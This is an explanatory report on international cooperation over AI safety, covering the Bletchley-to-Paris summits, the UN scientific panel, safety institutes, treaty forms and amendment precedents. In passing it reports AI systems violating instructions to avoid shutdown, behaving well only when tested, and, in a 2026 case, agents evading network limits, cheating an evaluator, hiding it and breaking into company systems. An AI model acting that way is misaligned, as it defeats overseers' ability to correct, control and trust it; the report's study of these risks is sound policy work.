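# Intergovernmental Cooperation on AI Safety: Institutional Designs and Their Precedents

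## Why governments cooperate on AI safety and what exists so far

Governments cooperate on AI safety to understand, test and limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. This cooperation took shape in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that many AI risks are international and need an international response. Three years later, the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and testing bodies from nine countries and the EU work in a common network. Governments have also begun to discuss incident reports, common standards and ways to check compliance. Most of these arrangements have precedents in nuclear energy, aviation, health, finance or climate policy.

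### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses much the same definition, covering models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones of the day. A model that meets this definition now may be well behind the most capable models a year later, so any agreement on frontier models has to keep up with new ones.

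Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Training at that scale takes large clusters of specialised chips, so proposals for monitoring AI often start with the hardware.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explained. If a model is good at hacking, its developer may train it to refuse requests from the public for help with hacking. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard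 to make test results informative about anything beyond the test setting.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Singapore and Canada use that name for theirs, while Britain has an AI Security Institute, the United States a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and France a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. These bodies usually need a developer's consent to test a model before release. The American center has agreements for such testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

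### The two main risks

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological or chemical weapon. One worry is that capable models may let novices carry out attacks that used to require experts.

Humans lose control of an AI system when it acts against its instructions, or against the interests of the people responsible for it, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The risk grows as AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, become more common. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists, concluded that nobody can yet guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that cases where they did not are accumulating. In laboratory experiments, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut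 down. The panel also found that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. This matters to every institution that relies on evaluations, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

Governments named these two risks at Bletchley in 2023 and again in Paris in November 2026. The International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts, also covers systemic risks, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarised as effects on labour markets and human autonomy. Some international bodies study those effects, but the institutes and agreements on frontier safety concentrate on misuse and control.

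### Few builders, users everywhere

The UN panel estimated that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. The estimate excludes clusters that their owners have kept secret. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 everywhere else, though "notable" is a looser category than "frontier". China had a fifth of the American computing power in the sample but well over half as many notable models, so computing power is only a rough guide to what a country can build.

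ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Oxford research that found only 32 countries host data centres for advanced AI and more than 150 have none. American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so even a country that hosts a data centre may depend on a foreign company to run it. A few other places have power through their role in chipmaking. The United Nations panel pointed to ASML in Europe and TSMC in East Asia, each with 80% or more of the world market for one step in making advanced chips.

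AI use is much more widespread than frontier AI development. More than a billion people talk to an AI system every week, and most of their governments have no frontier developer to regulate. According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the staff to assess the models their citizens use.

AI models can also cause harm outside the country where they were made. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported in November 2026 that AI agents had tried to hack other businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so they can neither monitor what users do nor recall the model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to protect even the country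 that adopts it, because people can access AI products across borders and the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders too.

Instead of negotiating, a powerful state can regulate at home and use its market or export controls to spread its rules abroad. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists this among five broad approaches to governing AI, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The United States has three quarters of the known computing power on its territory, so it could regulate most frontier development through domestic law alone, but not China's share. Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness, and they expected this pressure to grow as AI improved.

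### The cost of being careful alone

A simple game shows how that pressure works. Suppose that two countries, A and B, both have frontier developers. Each can be careful, which means holding a new model back until it has passed thorough tests, or it can hurry. The numbers are arbitrary and serve only to show the structure:

- A country that hurries while the other is careful gains a lead worth 3 points, and the other loses 3 by falling behind. If both do the same, nobody gains a lead.
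- Each country that hurries adds to the risk of a serious accident or misuse. That risk costs both countries 2 points, wherever the model came from.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A hurries** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If government B waits, government A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by waiting. If B hurries, A gets −4 by hurrying and −5 by waiting. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both hurry and get −4, though each would have got 0 if both had waited. Governments can end up in this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, without being reckless or misinformed.

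Whether the dilemma arises depends largely on how large governments believe the risk is. If the risk subtracted 4 points instead of 2, a country that hurried alone would get −1, which is worse than waiting. Each country would then be careful out of self-interest, even without an agreement. The dilemma arises only when a country thinks the lead is worth more than the share of the danger it brings on itself.

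An agreement can change the result by penalizing countries that hurry. In the table, hurrying always improves a country's own score by 1 point, so a penalty of more than 1 point removes the incentive if the partners detect every breach. If they detect only half of the breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2 points. Weaker detection therefore requires harsher penalties, which sovereign states rarely accept.

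Repetition also helps, because governments face this choice again with each generation of models. Suppose each country responds to a breach by hurrying in every later round. A government that cheats then gains 1 point once and loses 4 in each later round, so cheating would tempt it only if it valued each round at less than a fifth of the one before. But the threat works only if the other side notices the breach and later rounds still matter. A government that expects one decisive lead to settle the contest has little reason to fear retaliation.

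The real situation differs from the table in two ways that affect who has to take part. First, most countries have no frontier developer, so they can't choose between caution and hurry. They still lose 4 points when A and B both hurry, which gives them the most obvious interest in restraint. Second, the choice often belongs to companies. The private sector produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, by the UN panel's count, so a government that promises other countries it will be cautious needs some way to make its own firms comply.

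### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments have tried to build that cooperation mainly through summits and the United Nations. The main steps so far are these:

- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in the Bletchley Declaration.
- 2 November 2023: ten of those countries, the EU and ten companies backed joint testing of new models, in a UK government (2023) statement that did not include China.
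- 21 May 2024: leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration at the second summit, where companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as ITU records.
- 2024: national institutes founded what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
- February 2025: 58 states, including China, signed the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, on the list that the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) published.
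- 25 September 2025: the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance despite American opposition, as described in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.
- February 2026: experts released the second International AI Safety Report, the subject of AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).
- February 2026: India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series.
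- May 2026: the United States and China said they would work together on AI guardrails, with few details by mid-June, according to The Next Web (2026).
- 15–17 June 2026: leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met AI company executives at Évian in France.
- 1 July 2026: the UN's scientific panel published its first report.
- 6–7 July 2026: all 193 UN member states took part in the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva.
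- 16 July 2026: 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, as reported in Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).
- 23 September 2026: the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI.
- 9 November 2026: nine governments and nine companies signed the text that the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

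The United States and China, which have most of the computing power for AI, have joined some international efforts on AI safety but not others. Both attended the Bletchley summit, but only China signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain also declined to sign because, in its view, the text did not adequately address harder questions of national security, The Standard reported. Neither the United States nor China had signed the separate Paris Declaration when BetaKit covered it in November 2026.

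The purpose of the meetings has also shifted. The New Delhi meeting drew more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments and put development near the centre of its agenda, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. A state without data centres or developers may well find access to the technology more urgent than safety, and may be reluctant to sign an agreement that offers it only safety.

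### Six designs

Ho and colleagues described four models for international institutions, and *International AI Institutions* found seven, along with 49 proposals for new bodies. The safety institutions that governments have built or seriously discussed follow six designs, each of which addresses a different part of the dilemma above.

- In scientific assessment, a panel of experts reviews the evidence and reports what researchers know and where they disagree, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. It can change how large governments believe the risk to be.
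- Institute networks link national testing bodies, which compare methods so that an evaluation in one country is meaningful in another.
- Information-sharing covers warnings about incidents and direct lines between rival governments. It limits the damage once something has gone wrong, and it makes surprises less likely.
- Standards with audit combine common rules with an outside review of whether each state has adopted and applied them. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, are the usual models. States that fall short may pay for it in lost business, which works as a penalty.
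- Inspection sends an agency's staff to check whether a state is keeping its commitments, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. It raises the chance that partners detect a breach.
- Joint laboratories pool researchers and compute from several countries, on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics centre. Some would only study safety. The more ambitious versions would build frontier models under shared ownership, so that no member gains a lead over the others.

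## Legal form: from joint statement to treaty organisation

Governments can set up any of the six designs through a joint statement, a treaty or something in between. The choice affects how soon they can start, what they owe each other and who decides whether one of them has broken a promise.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three measures of how closely an international arrangement resembles law:

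- Obligation is how firmly an agreement binds. At the top of the scale, states accept an unconditional legal duty. At the bottom, they expressly deny any intention to be legally bound. Escape clauses and duties merely to "endeavour" fall in between.
- Precision is how exactly the rules define what states must do. The North American labour agreement, which requires "high labor standards", leaves almost everything to interpretation.
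- Delegation is how much authority states give to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes or make new rules.

An arrangement can be high on one measure and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security in Europe, is moderately precise, but to show that it was not a treaty, its parties ruled out registering it with the United Nations. Abbott and colleagues call an arrangement "hard" if it is high on all three measures, or at least on obligation and delegation.

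A stricter rule is not always more effective. Drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a "drive slowly" sign than for a speed limit of 55. Similarly, a binding and precise AI treaty could require less than a company already does.

### Five legal forms

The title of a document does not settle its legal status. Lawyers look at what the parties intended, which they infer from the wording, the negotiations and formalities such as ratification, the step by which a state confirms after signing that it accepts a treaty. Five forms are common:

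- A declaration is a joint statement of aims or promises. A government that ignores it may face criticism, but other governments have no legal claim against it.
- A memorandum of understanding is a working agreement, often between two agencies and usually non-binding. The British and American AI safety institutes announced one in April 2024 on research, standards and testing, as Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) records.
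- An informal body with a secretariat has regular meetings and permanent staff but no founding treaty. The Financial Action Task Force works this way, with staff based at the OECD in Paris. The G7 is looser still and has no permanent staff.
- A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Each protocol is a treaty in its own right, and states can join the convention without joining the protocol.
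- A treaty organisation has a founding treaty that gives it a budget, staff and powers of its own, as with the World Health Organization. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes such organisations from treaty secretariats, which have the narrower job of supporting an existing agreement.

### How current arrangements score

The table shows the three measures for five AI arrangements and, for comparison, for the type of safeguards agreement that most countries have with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

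| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris Declaration** | Low: no ratification or legal remedies | Low: few specifics and no deadlines | None |
| **The Network** | Low: voluntary cooperation | Low: general aims for members | Low: members keep their own authority |
| **UN scientific panel** | Low: states need not act on its findings | Low: no rules for states' conduct | Low: it assesses evidence but applies no rules |
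| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | High in form: a founding treaty | Low: broad aims | Moderate: administrative tasks |
| **Council of Europe convention** | High once in force, with wide exemptions | Low: "appropriate" measures | Low: recommendations only |
| **Nuclear safeguards agreement** | High: a binding treaty | High: detailed accounting rules | High: agency staff inspect and report |

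Companies signed the Paris Declaration alongside governments, and the text that the Government of the Netherlands published has no provisions for entry into force or withdrawal, although its repeated use of "commit" sounds like treaty language. One of the declaration's more concrete promises is to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reports would help.

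The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel by resolution in August 2025. The Assembly cannot legislate for its members, so governments are free to ignore what the panel finds. But the panel could start work without waiting for any parliament to ratify a treaty.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is more formal, because its founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes its broad aims as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The RCC, a regional communications body that includes Russia and several of its neighbours, lists the main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards,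 making systems compatible and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would require a member to hold back a dangerous model.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Drafting took two years and also involved the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

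The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under most of its articles, each party must "adopt or maintain" measures towards a general goal, such as adequate transparency. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures.

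The convention's exemptions exclude most of frontier safety. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A government could therefore comply fully while a company on its territory trained a model with dangerous hacking abilities, as long as the model was not yet available for use and testing it posed no such risk.

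Enforcement is mostly national. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes, but it has no court or inspectors to enforce compliance.

The convention was not in force in late October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the EU. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more eligible signatories had ratified on 23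 October, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

### The argument for binding agreements

Supporters of a binding AI treaty can argue from four premises:

1. Some governments would gain by breaking an agreement on AI safety while others kept it.
2. A legal promise costs more to break than a political one.
3. Partners can establish a breach only if the rules are precise and an outside body can apply them, and governments rarely accept this without a binding agreement.
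4. Governments will accept roughly the same substance in a binding agreement as in a non-binding one.

If all four hold, a treaty should restrain governments more than a declaration would.

The first premise depends on how governments see the danger. In the game between countries A and B, hurrying was no longer worthwhile once the expected harm was large enough. Governments that already want to be careful mainly need to know what the others will do, and a declaration may be enough for that. Countries also follow many technical standards because they expect others to.

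International law offers good support for the second premise. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation for any injury, and injured states may respond with proportionate measures of their own. The breaching state cannot excuse itself by citing its domestic law or a change of preferences. But most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues left open whether binding form makes much difference in practice without strong delegation. They observed that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that governments think it does.

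The third premise is true of courts, whose authority over states almost always comes with a binding agreement. It holds less well for other kinds of outside review. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, assesses countries' laws without a treaty of its own.

The fourth premise is the weakest. When a promise is binding, governments may dilute it, add exemptions or stay out. The Council of Europe's convention is binding, but it is imprecise and mostly leaves out models that are still in development. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration committed to being able to shut models down even during training and internal use. The declaration is easier to break, but it covers more of the work of frontier laboratories.

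### Soft law and networks of regulators

Soft law is the usual name for agreements that are weak on one or more of the three measures, especially obligation. It lets governments act before they know how much a rule will burden them. This matters for AI because a government that agrees to a testing rule today cannot predict which models it will cover in five years, or whether its companies will be ahead or behind. Soft law also leaves governments more control and makes it easier for states with different interests to compromise.

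There is also a practical case for non-binding agreements. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that negotiating and ratifying treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It predicts that progress will come first from non-binding agreements, within a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. *International AI Institutions* notes that American policy has also been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

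Soft agreements can harden over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an explicit statement of aspirations, and the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned many of them into legal duties. The ozone agreements instead began in 1985 with a framework convention that was binding but vague. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which has precise limits on named chemicals. But agreements do not always harden. According to Abbott and colleagues, the level of legalization in the whaling regime stayed largely constant even as its substance changed.

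Regulators in different countries can also cooperate directly, without going through foreign ministries, and can often agree on a method long before their governments could agree on a treaty. Kal Raustiala's *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002) studies networks of regulators in securities, competition and environmental regulation. It argues that these networks spread the methods of powerful regulators and help weaker ones build the capacity that treaties need. Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) describes networks whose members exchange information, help each other with enforcement or bring national rules closer together.

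This model fits the AI safety institutes well, but it is seriously limited because most of them depend on developers' consent for access. A securities regulator can usually compel domestic firms to hand over records, and may then be able to share them with a foreign counterpart. An institute that relies on consent cannot promise its partners access it does not have. A network can make tests more comparable, but the power to require them has to come from national law.

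Shaffer and Pollack showed in *Hard v. Soft Law* that soft and hard law often work against each other, and criticised earlier research for treating them almost entirely as alternatives or complements. A state that dislikes one body's rules can promote different ones in another. This could happen with AI, because the signatories in Paris want common technical standards for evaluating frontier models, and the new organisation in Shanghai also plans to harmonise technical standards. If the two sets diverge, a developer could choose the easier one and still claim to meet an international standard.

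### How long agreements take

Treaties are slow on average, but the precedents vary enormously:

| Agreement | Starting point | Text agreed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA Statute** | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| **Chernobyl notification convention** | Accident, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
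| **Chernobyl assistance convention** | Accident, April 1986 | September 1986 | February 1987 | 10 months |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Separate item in Geneva talks, 1968 | 1992 | April 1997 | about 29 years |
| **Council of Europe AI convention** | Drafting, 2022 | May 2024 | Not by late October 2026 | more than 4 years |

The two Chernobyl conventions are both binding, so legal form does little to explain why they were negotiated quickly. A disaster had just shown why they were needed, and the IAEA already existed to host the talks and run the system. The conventions also required relatively little of states, namely warnings and help after an accident. The chemical weapons negotiators had to agree on destroying existing arsenals and inspecting private chemical plants, and they worked during the Cold War for most of that time.

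The IAEA's founding looks fast partly because its statute left the hardest step for later. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, but the standard agreement for inspecting all the nuclear material of a non-nuclear state dates only from 1971, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made such inspections compulsory for its non-nuclear members. An AI agency could likewise open within a few years with weak powers, but it is much less certain that it would eventually gain strong ones.

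China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement a year later (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). That is fast for a treaty organisation, but this one had a powerful sponsor and broad aims, and its announced functions would require little of members.

### Changing the rules without a new treaty

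A treaty negotiated in only a year could be out of date a year later, so its amendment procedure may matter more than how quickly it was negotiated. The Council of Europe chose a slow procedure for its AI convention. After the organisation's Committee of Ministers approves an amendment, every party must accept it, so a single party can block it by doing nothing. The amendment takes effect 30 days after the last acceptance.

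Governments have found faster methods in other fields, such as shipping. Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and six sets of amendments failed to take effect because governments were too slow to accept them. The 1974 convention introduced a procedure called tacit acceptance for most technical rules. An amendment now takes effect on a set date, normally at least 18 months after adoption, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to bring in a new security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004.

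The detailed rules for aviation are in annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can change an annex by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of member states disapprove. A state that cannot comply with a rule may opt out by notifying the organisation how its practice differs. The whole process usually takes about two years because of technical preparation and consultation.

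The Montreal Protocol has the strongest procedure of the three. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, a step called an adjustment. They try to reach consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

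Suppose an AI treaty required outside testing of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If developers then learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, governments would have to lower the threshold to 10^25 to keep covering them. Under the Council of Europe's procedure, that change could be delayed indefinitely. Tacit acceptance would normally take at least a year and a half, by which time several new generations of models might have appeared. An aviation-style annex could change sooner, but a country with a frontier developer could opt out. An adjustment on the ozone model would take effect about six months after the vote and bind every party, so it comes closest to keeping pace with AI.

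A simplified amendment procedure would work only for changes that the treaty's drafters had foreseen. Governments could use it to raise or lower a compute threshold, like a limit on a chemical, but they would need a full amendment to address a new danger that had little to do with training compute. They could reduce this problem by writing a broad duty, such as testing any model that might cause serious harm, and letting an expert body decide which models qualify. The European Economic Community's founding treaty similarly contained a general ban on distorting competition, and the European courts and Commission gradually worked out what it meant. However, a broad duty requires governments to trust the expert body with wide discretion. During the 1998 negotiations on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for precise definitions of each crime to avoid such a broad delegation.

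The voting rule would be just as contentious. If an AI treaty copied the shipping rule but counted compute instead of tonnage, the United States, which has well over half of the known large-scale computing power, could block any change alone, but China could not. A rule of one vote per country would let states without a frontier developer outvote both. Testing methods could avoid this dispute, because the institutes can revise them for each new model without a treaty vote. The thresholds that trigger a legal duty could not avoid it, and a fast procedure for changing them would work only if the United States and China both agreed in advance that other countries could outvote them.

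## Shared scientific assessment

A scientific assessment body reports to governments what experts know and how confident they are. It does not set rules, and it usually does not run its own experiments. An AI safety institute, by contrast, tests models, and a standards body writes requirements for developers. Governments give up little authority when they create an assessment body, which helps explain why they founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) four years before they agreed on a climate treaty.

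### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It now has 195 member governments and a small secretariat, and hundreds of unpaid scientists write its reports. Separate working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Each report goes through these steps:

1. Experts draft an outline, and governments approve it.
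2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, makes the selection. For the sixth assessment it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
3. The authors write a first draft based on published research, and outside experts review it.
4. Experts and governments both review a second draft. The authors have to consider every comment, and separate review editors check that they do. The 2021 report on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments.
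5. Governments send written comments on the final draft of a short summary for policymakers.
6. Government delegates meet to approve the summary line by line, with the authors in the room to make sure that it still matches the science. They then accept the full report without editing it.

A full cycle takes five to seven years, and the sixth took nearly eight, from 2015 to 2023.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding later, because its own delegates agreed to the wording. It also gives governments a chance to remove what they dislike. At a 2014 session in Berlin, they cut the summary's figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, although the material stayed in the longer report.

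### How the ozone panels differ

The Montreal Protocol has its own expert panels on ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The parties must review the treaty's limits at least every four years, using the panels' assessments. They can also ask the panels specific questions at any time.

In 2018, for example, researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported no production since 2010. That November, the parties asked the panels how large the emissions were and where they might come from. The panels began reporting back the following year. Governments do not approve these reports line by line.

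The Montreal Protocol's technology panel includes employees of companies that make or use the chemicals it assesses. They may have a stake in the answer, but they also know whether a substitute works and what it costs. The protocol's parties usually ask its panels about a decision they are about to take, so the panels' answers are easier to act on than the IPCC's. The IPCC also takes requests, including one from the climate treaty's parties for a report on 1.5°C of warming, but most of its work consists of broad assessments.

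### The UN scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel must produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, and it can issue shorter briefs on specific topics. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it can study how criminals might use AI to make biological weapons but not military use of AI for the same purpose.

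The 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call and an independent review, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, provided money or other support.

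The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It could work that quickly partly because governments did not have to approve the text. No member had to endorse every point, but co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

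The preliminary report ranges from farming to child safety, so only part of it covers the dangers of frontier models. The panel declined to draw firm conclusions about some of the most serious dangers. For example, it found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that researchers still poorly understand how far this could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

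In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines a case from between May and July 2026, in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

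The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The panel described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider, but it did not recommend a policy. It also did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

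The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first full assessment is due in 2027, Capital FM reported. The next annual report will inform a second session of the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to review the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, by 96 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A shorter "Key Update" followed in October 2025 because AI capabilities had advanced.

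More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Governments can influence the work through these advisers, but they do not approve the text line by line.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence for several claims, including that confidence in the safety of frontier models rests largely on developers' goodwill. When the two bodies agree, therefore, they have not always reached their conclusions independently.

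| | Who chooses the experts | Do governments approve the text? | Time between main reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IPCC** | An elected bureau, from nominations | Yes, the summary line by line | Five to seven years or more |
| **Montreal Protocol panels** | Mainly the panels' co-chairs, with nominations from the parties | No | Four years, with answers to questions in between |
| **UN scientific panel** | The General Assembly, after an open call | No | One year, with briefs in between |
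| **International AI Safety Report** | The chair and organisers, while governments nominate advisers | No | About one year, with updates in between |

### What the Global Dialogue did with the findings

The panel presents its annual report to governments at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every UN member could attend the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The delegations had received the panel's report only days before.

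The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled one hour on the first morning for the panel's presentation. ITU reported that participants then held four sets of discussions on the findings. One set covered AI's opportunities and its social and economic effects, and another covered divides between countries.

The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a text negotiated by governments. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two listed on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page are that AI has great promise if governments weigh it against the risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. Few governments would have disputed either point before the panel existed.

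Participants also called for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But the Dialogue cannot turn findings into rules. A Montreal Protocol panel reports to parties that can vote on new limits at their next meeting, whereas the UN panel is not backed by a treaty, although it has offered to take on tasks set by member states.

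### The case for shared evidence

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, put the case for such bodies strongly. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argued that durable action depends on shared scientific foundations. The reasoning behind this view has four steps:

1. Governments disagree about AI safety partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.
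2. Experts can establish the main facts before it is too late to act on them.
3. Governments will believe experts whom they helped to choose.
4. Governments that believe the same facts will want compatible rules.

In the game between countries A and B, both hurried when the risk meant a loss of 2 points and were careful when it meant a loss of 4. If the true loss is 4 but governments believe it is 2, a credible report could remove the dilemma by itself.

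However, Finlay's main examples do not test this reasoning, because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets rules and CERN runs experiments. Ozone and climate are closer precedents, but they support different conclusions.

### Evidence that comes too late

The UN panel calls the timing problem an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Scientific certainty can take decades. The IPCC, for example, concluded in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate, but it did not call human-caused warming "unequivocal" until 2021.

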